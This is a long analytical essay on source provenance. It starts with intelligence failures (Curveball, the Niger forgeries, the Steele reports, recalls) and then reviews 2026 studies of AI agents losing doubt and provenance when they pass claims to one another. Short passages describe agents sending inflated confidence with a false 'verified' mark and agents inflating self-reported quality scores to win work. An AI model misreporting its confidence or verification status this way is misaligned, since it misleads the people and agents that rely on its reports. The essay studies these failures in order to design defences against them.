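Much of the supposed corroboration did not test Curveball's main claim. In December 2002 an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, summarised the reasons for believing him. Curveball's account was detailed, some buildings existed where he had placed them, and US contractors had shown that his design worked. But a chemical engineer who was lying could also describe a workable design and real buildings. These findings were nearly as probable if the plants were imaginary as if they were real, so their likelihood ratios were close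 to 1. Analysts already had a better test in satellite images, which showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used, but they explained the wall away as a possible Iraqi deception.

The commission concluded that criticism of Curveball grew less pointed in writing and at each higher level of the CIA. In autumn 2002 a German representative told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, but warned that his service would officially deny saying so. At a meeting in December, the division chief's staff argued forcefully against relying on him. But the assistant's summary opened with the judgement that he was credible, and mentioned only near the end that the Germans might be lowering their own assessment. McLaughlin did not remember receiving a specific warning, and George Tenet, the CIA's director, denied hearing of any before the war. The commission found no evidence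 that anyone passed the criticism on to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, before he used Curveball's claims in a speech to the United Nations on 5 February 2003.

Curveball's reports did receive something close to a two-part grade. In April 2002 another foreign service that received them told the CIA that it was "not convinced" he was wholly reliable and that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but that it was inclined to believe a significant part of what he said. This amounted to a low grade for the source and a fairly high one for his story. CIA analysts gave more weight to the grade for the story, much as Samet's captains relied on the number more than the letter. That grade also came partly from the story's fit with what the analysts already expected. Readers of the October estimate saw neither grade, only the word "credible".

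### The Steele reports

Steele was working for Fusion GPS, a firm that the Clinton campaign was indirectly paying to research Trump. The FBI used his reports in four applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in national security cases. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, published *Review of Four FISA Applications and Other Aspects of the FBI's Crossfire Hurricane Investigation*. He identified 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications but found no evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the surveillance.

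Steele had not witnessed the events he reported. He relied on a main contact, who had gathered information from other people. When the FBI interviewed this contact in January 2017, his account differed from Steele's in ways that raised doubts about the reports. The FBI did not tell the court about these discrepancies in its later applications.

The article appeared on Yahoo News on 23 September 2016 and concerned Page's alleged meetings with senior Russians. The FBI cited it in its first application, in October, in a passage about Page's denial of the allegations. The bureau told the court it did not believe Steele had given the information directly to the news organisation. Horowitz found that the FBI based this belief on the false premise that Steele had shared his research only with the FBI and Fusion GPS. The FBI's own file showed that he had also shared it with the State Department.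 Steele later acknowledged in a court filing that he had spoken to journalists about his work. Some FBI officials learned of this before the final application, but the FBI did not correct the statement.

Horowitz therefore criticised what the FBI told the court about the article's origin. His 17 findings did not include a finding that the FBI had counted the article as independent confirmation of Steele. There was still a danger of circular reporting, because a judge who read Steele's allegations and then a similar press account had been assured that Steele was not the article's direct source. It would have been safer to leave the article's origin open.

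The FBI did assess its source in the applications, writing that Steele's earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". Horowitz found that no criminal proceeding had used it, and that an FBI unit reviewing Steele's past work considered it only "minimally corroborated". A correct assessment would have solved only part of the problem, because it would have rated Steele and not the people who supplied his information. The FBI also had to keep a file supporting each factual statement, but for an informant's claim, the file could show that the application repeated the informant accurately without showing that the claim was true.

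### Burn notices and recalls

A burn notice is an intelligence agency's official warning to other agencies that a source is unreliable, often because he invented information, and that they should disregard what he supplied. A recall withdraws a particular report. An agency can issue a burn notice without a recall, as Defense HUMINT did with the source linked to the INC.

Defense HUMINT announced in May 2002 that the source was a fabricator, but it neither recalled his report on mobile plants nor attached the notice to the electronic copy. To connect the report with the notice, an analyst had to remember the notice and recognise whose report it was, which was not always obvious from the text. By July analysts were using the report again, and it contributed to the October estimate and to Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the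 speech, but he said he had not realised that the information came from this source.

Recalling a report does not correct the documents that used it. The CIA recalled its three Niger reports in early April 2003, after the IAEA had exposed the forgeries. In a June memo, its analysts told Tenet that they no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad, but the agency did not share the memo outside its own walls. When the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004, neither the CIA nor the DIA had published a correction outside its own organisation.

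Britain had similar delays. In July 2003 its Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) withdrew two reports from September 2002 because it no longer trusted the chain of sources. The alleged original source had denied supplying the information. Blair and his defence secretary learned of the withdrawal only through the Butler Review a year later. In October 2004 the government told Parliament that the head of SIS had written to its intelligence committee about two lines of reporting that the review had questioned (Hansard, 2004). One included the claim that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes, and the other came from a foreign service and concerned biological agent.

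Agencies sometimes have a reason to delay a recall. CIA managers did not want to disavow Curveball and then find that his story held up when their officers questioned him. But analysts investigating in Iraq had concluded by October 2003 that he was a fabricator, and the CIA did not recall his reports until about seven months later. It could have warned readers that the reports were under review without first settling whether he was telling the truth.

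### What a message would need to carry

In the Niger case, readers needed a way to trace the claim to the original document. The source line "foreign government service" identified only the last organisation to pass on the claim, which may not have known who wrote the papers. The Senate committee found that rules protecting sources encouraged officers to remove relevant details, so analysts had to rely on vague descriptions. A code that stays the same in every report can still show that two claims have the same source without revealing that source. If a foreign service refuses to say where it got something, the message should list the origin as unknown.

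The identifier also has to match across organisations. If France and the United States had given the same papers different codes, their assessments would still have looked independent. With a shared code, someone who had never seen the papers could have known that both assessments relied on them. A shared code would also have reduced Curveball's hundred reports to one entry. The Yahoo News article would have needed a link to Steele, or at least a mark showing that the FBI had not established the article's origin.

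The message should also name whoever vetted the source and state what they checked. The Butler Review, in an extract published by The Independent, includes the questions of whether everyone along the chain quoted the informant properly and whether he had credible access to the facts. For Curveball, an honest record would have stated that no US officer had confirmed his access. A chained message that simply lists the handlers could have hidden this, because Defense HUMINT would have appeared in the list although it had checked nothing. For Steele's reports, the record would also have to cover his contact and the contact's own sources.

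Finally, a recall has to reach everyone who used the report, including people who know it only from a summary. In 2005 the WMD Commission found that US agencies still had no electronic means of tracking which sources a finished assessment or briefing relied on. To correct such a document, someone must be able to trace the bad source to every later claim that depended on it. The recall notice must also stay attached to the original report, so that an analyst who opens it months later sees the warning.

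## How much doubt AI agents lose when they pass claims on

Doubts about the informant Curveball faded as reports moved up through the CIA. In 2026, several research teams studied what happens to doubts and details when AI agents pass claims to one another. Some measured how unsure each model was. Others checked whether a claim kept its meaning, or whether the next agent could still tell that the claim's source was weak.

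### One message for many states of doubt

Shi and colleagues illustrate the loss with an agent that has to choose a search query. Suppose one agent gives its favourite query a probability of 95% and two alternatives 3% and 2%. Another gives the same three queries 36%, 34% and 30%. Both send their favourite, so the search tool receives the same text from an agent that was almost certain and one that was close to guessing.

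No analysis of that text can separate the two cases, because the text is the same in both. The next agent can still judge whether the query looks sensible, or search again if the results are poor, but it is then making its own estimate of the risk, without access to the first agent's doubt. This is true only when the message contains just the choice. If the first agent also sent its three probabilities, the next agent could tell the two cases apart.

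To test how much doubt different messages preserve, the researchers used Qwen-1.5B, a very small open model (one whose weights anyone can download). It answered questions that required combining facts from several places, with the help of a web search. They sampled 20 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If the answers were scattered over many groups, they labelled the model uncertain. A predictor then had to recover this label from the final answer, either alone or with one addition:

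| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen uncertain case above a randomly chosen certain one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It is a safer measure than accuracy here because the labels may be unbalanced. In a related analysis of 600 questions, the model was highly uncertain on about 79%. If the main test had a similar split, a predictor that always answered "uncertain" would have matched the accuracy of the description in words.

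Shi and colleagues argue that these results support passing on the model's internal state. A written explanation includes only the reasons for doubt that the model can express. The internal state exists before the model settles on an answer, so it may retain alternatives that never reach the text. Besides passing activations directly, they suggest two lighter options. One converts the internal state into a calibrated score, which again reduces the doubt to a single number. The other encodes the doubt as a few vectors added to the next model's input.

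The experiment supports part of this case. The internal state carried information that the other messages lacked, but the description in words achieved about two thirds of the internal state's improvement over the bare answer. The next agent can also use a description in words to decide what to check. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looks up the composer of the music for *The Dark Knight* and names Hans Zimmer, although the film had two composers. Any agent could use a note about the second composer, as could a person investigating the mistake later, whereas only a compatible model could use a vector. Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary when people need to inspect the result.

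The test also measured whether answers were stable, not whether they were true. A model that reads one forged document and gives the same false answer 20 times counts as certain. Its internal state might carry that certainty to the next agent, which would still need to be told that everything came from one document. Passing on internal states can therefore make stated confidence more accurate, but it does not replace a record of provenance.

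### Whose confidence a number describes

*Lost in Communication*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined a simple hand-off in which a subagent answered a question and an orchestrator, the agent that assigns work and collects results, relayed the answer. The researchers applied four standard measures of uncertainty to both agents, using three open models on tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content was fixed.

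This result makes sense because standard measures capture how sure a model is of its own output. Suppose a subagent guesses that a bridge is 340 metres long. The orchestrator can be almost certain that "340 metres" is the right thing to write, since that is what the subagent told it. A developer who measures only the orchestrator's confidence would not see that the figure was a guess. The result does not show whether the orchestrator would take the subagent's doubt into account if it received that doubt in a separate field.

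In their survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking what an uncertainty signal is about and whose uncertainty it expresses. Either can change while the number stays the same. In the bridge example, 0.95 could be confidence in the stated length of the bridge or in the accuracy of the copying. They also argue that human oversight at the end cannot restore a signal that was lost between two software components.

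An agent's stated confidence may be unreliable even when it is passed on unchanged. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

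### Claims passed through five agents

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, followed claims through longer chains. They used claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. Each claim passed through five agents, and every agent had to write "a concise verified summary" for the next, although none received new evidence. The agents ran on small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some chains used the same model for all five steps, and the mixed chain always used Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite in that order.

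A separate language model compared each summary with the original claim. The table shows the percentage of summaries that still made substantially the same claim, whatever the wording. "With record" means the agents also received structured information about the claim's support and origin.

| Agent | Mixed chain, text only | Mixed chain, with record | Same model, text only | Same model, with record |
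|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 74.7 | 98.1 |
| 2 | 90.3 | 100.0 | 68.9 | 97.3 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 100.0 | 65.8 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 41.6 | 95.8 | 64.0 | 97.0 |
| 5 | 31.3 | 95.7 | 62.7 | 97.0 |

By the end of the mixed text-only chain, 29% of summaries had added information to the claim, 21% contradicted it, 12% had lost it, and 7% kept only part of it. The share of statements in the summaries that were unsupported by either the original claim or the available evidence rose from 6% to 59%, compared with a rise from 21% to 31% in the same-model chains.

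These results are not enough to conclude that mixing models causes the damage. About three fifths of the fall in the mixed chain happened at one step, when Mistral received Llama's summary. Mistral may have summarised poorly, or the text it received may already have been hard to summarise, and the two can't be separated because the order of the models never changed. Part of the steep decline also comes from the mixed chain's high starting point. Its first agent, Qwen, kept the meaning in 93.5% of cases, compared with an average of 74.7% for the first agents in the five same-model chains.

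The original claims were also plain statements without "perhaps" or "reportedly", so the experiment measured changes in content, not the loss of expressed doubt. A claim that reached the fifth agent unchanged was still unsupported. The instruction to write a "verified" summary may have encouraged the agents to correct or elaborate on claims they could not check.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) examined expressed doubt by having AI systems retell texts in long chains, as in the game of telephone. About two thirds of the tracked details disappeared within the first 20 retellings. Places, organisations and key figures tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and qualifiers vanished quickly. Even so, texts with different levels of certainty converged on moderate confidence rather than simply becoming more certain. A wild guess would gain credibility and a solid finding would lose some, so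 readers can infer little about the original from a measured tone after many retellings.

### Whether the agents carried the record

In the "with record" chains, each agent received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return all of it in a structured format. After five agents, about 3% of the statements in the mixed chain were unsupported additions, compared with 59% without the record.

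The record may not account for all of the improvement. A form with a box for the claim encourages an agent to copy the claim rather than rewrite it, as it would for a summary. In the mixed chain, every output from the first three agents kept the original meaning, which would be easy to achieve by copying. A fairer comparison would have included agents that filled in the same form without any information about origin. Cao and Dou leave testing individual components to future work.

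Cao and Dou acknowledge that the high pass rate at the end of their mixed chain does not mean the record was preserved throughout. They checked whether each agent returned the fields it had been given, in a valid format. Mistral's outputs passed 64.6% of the time, and Granite's, later in the chain, passed 99.93% of the time. Granite could not have repaired a damaged record without seeing the original. Either the software gave it a complete record again, or it accurately copied records that Mistral had already damaged.

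The percentages for the five steps imply that between 64.2% and 64.6% of the mixed chains passed the check at every step. For the same-model chains, the range is wider, from about 52% to 84%. Some failures may have been formatting errors that left the information readable. Even so, at least one agent returned a faulty record in more than a third of the mixed chains, which is a poor basis for a protocol that relies on agents to copy the record themselves.

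### Observation, testimony and hearsay

A record of origin is useful only if agents can fill it in correctly. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, tested whether models can tell how a source came to know something. They used three labels:

- observation, when the source saw the event
- testimony, when the source heard about it from someone who saw it
- hearsay, when the report passed through at least one person who did not see it

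Under their rules, an agent may state an observation as fact, but should attribute testimony to its source and hedge hearsay. It must also mark its own inferences, although this test did not score them.

Twelve models read accounts of a fact passing from person to person in up to six steps. The most serious error was labelling hearsay as testimony, because this makes a rumour look like a first-hand account. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes. GPT-4o-mini mislabelled 44 of 60 hearsay reports in this way. Replacing ordinary prose with a simple list of who told whom helped some models and harmed others. GPT-4.1's errors fell from 15 to 1, while GPT-4o's rose from 0 to 29.

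In a harder version, a rival chain of reports named a different culprit. Opus, Sonnet and o3 still never presented hearsay as testimony, but GPT-4.1 did so in 33% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38%.

The wording of the labels also mattered. In an early version, Jiao and colleagues defined "told" as hearing something from a specific named person, so a rumour counted as a first-hand report whenever the last person to repeat it had a name. The models appeared to fail the test because they followed this definition. The label has to show whether the teller established the fact, which can't be determined from a name.

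### What survives a written briefing

*LaunderBench* also contains 100 sets of web pages about invented subjects. Each set has five pages that make the same claim, all tracing back to one weak origin. In one set, several pages call the melting point of a fictional bronze well established, but the figure comes from a blog post by a hobbyist who admits it is a hunch.

When the models read the pages themselves, seven of the twelve presented the weak claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases. GPT-5.5, o3 and the three Claude models did so in 5% or fewer. These five also accepted 79% to 100% of matching claims backed by independent primary records, so their low rates did not come from rejecting every claim.

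In the hand-off test, a model read the pages and wrote a briefing, then answered the question from the briefing alone. In one version the model also passed on a label it had chosen for the claim's origin, and in another it received a record written by Claude Opus. The last three columns show how many of the 100 weak claims the model called established.

| Model | Weak origins it recognised when asked | Own briefing only | Own briefing and label | Briefing and Opus's record |
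|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o shows most clearly how doubt disappears when an agent passes claims on. It could recognise almost every weak origin, but after reading its own briefing, it called three quarters of the claims established. The label corrected nearly all of these errors. GPT-4o-mini benefited much less from the label because it had usually chosen the wrong one.

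A fixed English sentence worked as well as a record with the same content in a format designed for software. With either version, the four models accepted none of the 400 weak claims and all 384 well-supported ones. When Opus instead explained the claim's basis in its own words, the models still rejected every weak claim but accepted only 344 of the 384 well-supported ones. Opus had sometimes added reservations that went beyond its judgement about the sources, so free prose can add doubt as well as remove it.

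The models almost always followed the label. Jiao and colleagues repeated the test with records from GPT-4.1-mini, which had wrongly labelled 41 of the weak claims as independently supported. The four models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong label, and in none of the 236 with a correct one. This is unsurprising, since they had been told to take the record into account and could not see the original pages, but it means that one unreliable labeller can mislead every agent that later receives the claim.

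Each test involved a single claim and a single hand-off, so the tests do not show whether a label would still be attached after passing through five agents or being included in a report with 30 claims. The labels also had no option for one genuine source that other pages repeat. The researchers have since added a count of independent sources to the record.

A small pilot with 30 of the scenarios tested how agents treat a claim when the warning about its weak origin is lost before they start reading. When every page kept the warning, neither GPT-4o-mini nor Claude Haiku called any claim established. When the agent received only confident repetitions, GPT-4o-mini called the claim established in 23 cases and Haiku in 5.

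A label also gives the next agent nothing to check. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), removing supporting tool observations from subagents' messages to an orchestrator reduced success more than removing the subagent's summary of its progress and uncertainty, or its request for a change of plan. This order is tentative because each result is an average of only two runs, but it suggests that an orchestrator benefits from seeing evidence as well as a statement of doubt.

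### Facts lost in discussion

Agents that discuss a question have more chances than agents in a chain to correct each other, but also more chances to leave things out. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, divided the facts of each case among several agents, gave each agent a starting opinion and let them talk for three rounds. The cases were 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news topics. GPT-5 had marked the facts that could change how someone judged the case.

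The table shows the percentage of these critical facts that still appeared in at least one agent's final statement, in groups where every agent could read every other:

| Model | Moral disputes | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3 | 71.5 |

Interaction caused much of the loss. On the news topics, GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of the critical facts in discussion but only 19.2% over three rounds without contact between agents. The surviving facts were also more general than the lost ones. GPT-5 rated the surviving facts, taken together, as misleading about the case in 58% of the news topics and 65% of the moral disputes.

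Some loss is reasonable, since a conclusion does not need to repeat every detail. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate useful summarising from harmful omission. Human annotators also agreed only moderately on which facts were critical. In a further test, groups of agents discussed disputes that a single model judged correctly when given all the facts, and reached the wrong verdict in 19.2% of them. Lost facts may explain these errors, but so may the partial information and assigned opinions the agents started with.

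Telling agents to be stubborn kept their opinions further apart but saved few additional facts, so agents that still disagree may have lost the evidence anyway. A group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts on news topics, close to the average of about 56% for the three models' separate results in the table. Mixing models didn't solve the problem here, but it also didn't produce the collapse seen in Cao and Dou's chain.

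### How far the results apply to the strongest models

All the studies that compared plain text with a fuller message found that the fuller message helped, whether it added a description of doubt, a label, a structured record or the underlying evidence. None of them compared these additions with each other on the same task, so they don't show which one a protocol should adopt first.

The exact rates are a poor guide to stronger systems, because Shi and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and none of Cao and Dou's models had more than 8 billion. A more capable model should be better at copying a form or repeating a sentence unchanged. *LaunderBench* provides the best evidence of improvement, because the strongest models it tested labelled hearsay perfectly and rarely accepted weak claims.

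Some of those good results depended on obvious clues. Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of page sets in the same neutral style. The sets in each pair differed only in two citations, which made the pages rest on either one origin or two. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 cases with one origin and 93 with two. For Opus the figures were 0 and 50. Claude Sonnet, which had accepted none of the weak claims in the main test, accepted 53 with one origin and 62 with two. It had apparently been reacting to text in the weak source that called the claim a guess, and it made little use of the citations.

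The strongest models took these tests as readers of the original pages, and nobody in these studies measured how often GPT-5.5 or Opus leaves out a doubt when writing an ordinary briefing for another agent. The four models whose briefings lost the doubt were all from the older GPT-4 family. Recognising a weak origin doesn't guarantee that a model will report it, since GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 weak origins and still failed to pass that knowledge on.

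## What the message should contain, field by field

In an ordinary briefing, an agent can leave out a claim's weak origin without anyone noticing. If the message has a set field for the origin, the omission shows up as a blank. The failures described so far call for seven such fields. Who can edit them also matters, because an agent that can edit every field can make a weakly sourced claim look well sourced as easily as it can in plain text.

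| Field | Who writes it | What a later agent may do | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The agent that first makes it | Make a new claim linked to it | "May default" turns into "will default" |
| Evidence roots | The software that fetched each item | Add roots, never remove them | One article passes for three |
| Kind of step | The software that ran the step | Nothing | A model's guess looks like a database entry |
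| Handlers | The software that delivers the message | Nothing | Nobody can find where an error came in |
| Each handler's record in the subject | An outside registry | Look up a newer record | A poor handler gets the same trust as a good one |
| Sender's confidence | The sender | Add its own figure beside it | A guess and a firm finding look the same |
| Verification status | Whoever carried out the check | Add a further check | Repetition passes for checking |

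"Software" here means the ordinary code that runs tools and delivers messages. Language models are a poor choice for this work, as the faulty records in Cao and Dou's chains showed.

### What goes into the fields

"The supplier is in trouble" is too vague to pass on, because two agents could agree on it but mean different things. A better version is "The supplier will fail to pay at least one debt on time between 1 December 2026 and 31 March 2027." Someone can later mark this true or false, which is necessary for measuring calibration.

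*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows how much a claim's meaning can change when nothing keeps the claim fixed. Agents turned five product reports into advertisements over three hand-offs, and GPT-5 scored each advertisement from 1 to 10 on how much it had drifted from its report. The averages ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. Advertising invites exaggeration, so ordinary briefings probably drift less.

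The message should also state the conditions under which the claim holds. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) describes a system that compared statements from physics textbooks and found 19 genuine contradictions. In every case, both statements were right in their own setting. For example, a photon's momentum is Planck's constant divided by its wavelength, while a thrown ball's is its mass times its velocity. If an agent leaves out the words "for a photon", it creates a conflict between the two statements that more evidence can't resolve.

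Fixed wording is not enough if two agents understand a word differently. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to certify that agents understand their terms the same way. For a claim about default, it is simpler to spell out the event, as the version above does.

Each evidence root needs an identifier and the passage that bears on the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence that supports a conclusion from material that merely influenced the agent. Suppose an agent finds the name of the supplier's lender in a brochure, searches for news about the lender, and finds an article that gives reason to expect a default. The brochure influenced the search but doesn't support the conclusion, yet a log of everything the agent opened would list it alongside the article.

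The verification status should record which check took place, who did it and what remains unchecked. The receiving agent should never treat a blank as a pass. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) proposes a hand-off record with a list of unresolved items, such as a software component whose version nobody checked.

An experiment with the LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP), which attaches a confidence score and a verification status to every result, shows why the sender should not fill in this field. In *LDP*, Prakash (2026) gave an agent 15 tasks that involved combining the opinions of three others, and a judge model scored the results out of 10. The average score was 7.85 without this metadata, 7.65 with accurate metadata, and 6.85 when one agent's answer carried an inflated confidence of 0.99 and a false "verified" mark.

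A verification field next to a confidence score seems to help only when the sender cannot write it. Prakash concludes that the score needs such a field, but the misleading messages had one, and its content was false. It is also uncertain whether those messages did any harm, because with 15 tasks and widely varying scores, a drop of one point could be chance.

A handler's record has the same weakness. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026), Prakash's follow-up paper, points out that agents competing for work gain by inflating the quality scores they report. If someone else runs the registry, agents lose the easiest way to inflate their scores.

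The record should also be specific, because a good record on legal clauses is little evidence of an agent's skill with company accounts. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises indemnification clauses with a reliability of about 0.91. The agent's entry lists the benchmark, its size and date, and the model version. Others can repeat the test, so an exaggerated figure is easier to expose. The entry also includes a warning that accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), and it expires after thirty days.

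### Which steps can add evidence

The "kind of step" field is meant to stop a model's opinion from passing as an observation. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes how this happens. An agent calls a tool named "risk expert", which sends the question to a second language model. That model answers "high risk", and the software files the answer with the results of database queries. The agent then cites it as something the system observed.

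Romanchuk and Bondar divide tools into three classes:

- Observers report the state of the outside world, as a sensor or a database query does.
- Computations transform existing observations in a fixed way, for example by sorting or filtering them.
- Generators produce new statements, as language models do.

The output of an observer or a computation can serve as an observation, but the output of a generator cannot. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that without this distinction, circular justification is unavoidable. They assume that the system treats statements from agents and tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets models' statements affect how firmly it asserts a claim.

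Suppose an agent's model states that the supplier will default. A tool passes the statement to a second model, which agrees. The system files the agreement as an observation and uses it to raise the status of the first statement. One model's statement now counts as evidence for another's, although neither model has new information about the supplier. Using a better second model would not fix this, but labelling the tool as a generator would, because the system would no longer count the agreement as an observation.

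This is a sound account of two models that exchange opinions about the same facts. Romanchuk and Bondar also present it as a result about a common way of building agents, not about every possible design. But their sample code rates everything from a generator as weak, which is too strict in at least two cases.

The first is reading. Suppose a model reads the supplier's 200-page loan agreement and reports a clause that lets the lender demand early repayment, and that in tests it reported such a clause in 95% of agreements that had one and 5% of those that did not. For a decider that has not read the agreement, the report has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, in favour of the clause being there. The evidence came from the document, but the decider got it through the model's generated report. A good message would record fetching the document and reading it as separate steps, with the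 model's error rate attached to the second.

The other case is checking a proof. A proof adds no observation, but Romanchuk and Bondar also accept inference rules whose correctness someone has established independently. If a proof-checking program accepts the proof, it doesn't matter that a language model wrote it, because the check is a computation. A model that checks the proof by reading it can also add evidence. If it passes 95% of sound proofs and 10% of flawed ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. A second reading by the same model adds less, because the model will tend to miss the same flaws.

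Output from observers can also be misleading. A thermometer can break, and a database query can return a row that a language model wrote. A tool's class therefore indicates what kind of error to expect, but the weight given to its output has to come from measured error rates.

*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) applies a similar rule to records of how AI agents behaved in tests. Software determines whether a finding is "proven" and ignores the producer's own claim about it. A finding can earn the label only if program code or an identified person decided it on suitable evidence. A model's judgement never qualifies, however many models agree. The drawback is that some harms, such as an invented clinical fact, may be detectable only by a model. Bousetouane sends such findings to a person for review, which is a reasonable way to use a model's judgement without treating it as an observation.

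### The graded message

The simplest design adds the two Admiralty grades to the claim. In the supplier example, a newspaper reports on 30 November that the supplier has missed a loan payment. A research agent reads the article and infers that a default is likely:

```
Claim:        The supplier will fail to pay at least one debt on time
              between 1 December 2026 and 31 March 2027.
Source:       B (usually reliable)
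Information:  3 (possibly true)
Graded by:    intake service, 1 December 2026
Confidence:   0.70, research agent
Checks:       none; nobody has asked the lender
```

The message is short, and the decider can sort hundreds like it by grade. A separate service assigns the grades, so the research agent does not rate itself. But one letter cannot describe both the newspaper and the research agent's prediction of a default, and the B describes only the newspaper. Like the original Admiralty grades, these grades cannot show that several messages come from the same article.

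### The chained message

A chained message replaces the single letter with a list of every person and program that handled the claim. Raja takes the rules for such a list from the study of hadith, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. These reports reached scholars through long chains of narrators, some of whom were forgetful or dishonest. Scholars required each report to come with its chain, called an isnad, and graded the narrators in biographical records. Raja's isnad framework treats web scrapers, AI models and human contributors as narrators.

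```
Claim:        The supplier will fail to pay at least one debt on time
              between 1 December 2026 and 31 March 2027.
Handlers:
  1. Newspaper, article of 30 November: reported a missed payment
     Record in company news: reliable
  2. Page reader, version 1.2: extracted the text
     Record in news pages: reliable
  3. Research agent, model version 5: inferred a coming default
     Record in company finance: acceptable
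  4. Briefing agent, model version 5: shortened the text
     Record in company finance: no grade yet
Gaps:         none
Chain grade:  acceptable
Confidence:   0.70, research agent
Checks:       compared with company files; no clear result
```

The framework grades a chain by its weakest handler, and a missing step limits the claim to a "weak" grade. An independent chain can raise the grade within limits. Each handler has a separate grade for each subject, and a new model version starts without any. A separate check compares the claim with what the system already holds, because a good chain can still deliver a false statement. Based on both results, the system uses the claim, sends it for review or quarantines it. The message above would go to a human reviewer, since its chain is middling and the content check was inconclusive.

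Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. The test used two scrapers and two AI models that processed the text, and software inserted errors such as swapped digits and dropped negations at a set rate for each. The framework then had to work out the handlers' grades from a sample of audited claims:

| Handler | Error rate | Grade the framework reached |
|---|---|---|
| Newer scraper | 1% | Reliable |
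| Better model | 2% | Acceptable |
| Worse model | 15% | Rejected in 49 of 50 cases, weak in one |
| Older scraper | 18% | None |

The framework quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected handler, about 29% of the claims in the evaluation. This shows that the software followed its rule and could identify the handler responsible each time, but not that the rule is efficient. The worse model damaged only 15% of what it handled, so most of the quarantined claims were probably correct.

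The framework never graded the worst handler. Raja attributes this to too few audited claims, since each handler needs enough evidence in each subject separately. Grading by subject does carry that risk, but the explanation doesn't fit well with the description of the test, in which the software chose between two scrapers at random with equal probability. The older scraper would therefore have handled about half the claims.

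The other admitted failure is that the system released very little. None of the claims it released contained an inserted error, but it released at most 4.8% of all claims in the main comparison. In a separate trial, looser settings raised this to 10%, and the framework then recovered at most one of the four grades. Raja blames the content check, which mostly compared words and returned no verdict on most real prose. The low release rate made it impossible to run the planned comparison, at equal output, with a system that relied on stated confidence. That comparison would have shown little anyway, because the confidence scores in the test were unrelated to the errors.

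### Weakest link or multiplication

If five agents handle a claim in turn and each passes on 95% of claims faithfully, the weakest-link rule gives the chain a reliability of 0.95, the same as for a single handler. Multiplying the five rates gives 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.

Multiplication is right if the handlers' errors are independent and nobody repairs them. The weakest-link figure is the most favourable possible, and is right only if all five handlers fail on exactly the same claims. At the other extreme, if no two handlers fail on the same claim, the chain is faithful 75% of the time. Agents built on the same model may share many errors, so their actual figure may be well above the 77% that multiplication gives.

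This matters more when the source is reliable. Suppose an unfaithful copy is equally likely to say "default" or "no default". For an article that is right 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio after five handlers is about 2.2 under the weakest-link rule and 1.9 under multiplication. For a source that is right 99% of the time, it is 28 and 7. A long chain weakens good evidence the most, and the weakest-link rule understates that loss.

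Raja prefers the weakest link because the framework stores grades such as "acceptable", which can't be multiplied. It uses grades because invented decimals would look more exact than the evidence allows. Raja makes an exception for steps in which a model writes new text. Such a step may repair an earlier error, so it can raise the grade as far as the model's own if independent chains support the repair. Raja accepts that two passes through the same lossy step are worse than one, but the current software does not penalise the second pass. A reasonable compromise is to use grades while evidence is scarce and to multiply once the registry has measured error rates, with an allowance for handlers that share a model.

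### The root-listed message

A chained message still leaves the decider to work out whether two chains begin at the same place. A root-listed message states it directly:

```
Claim:        The supplier will fail to pay at least one debt on time
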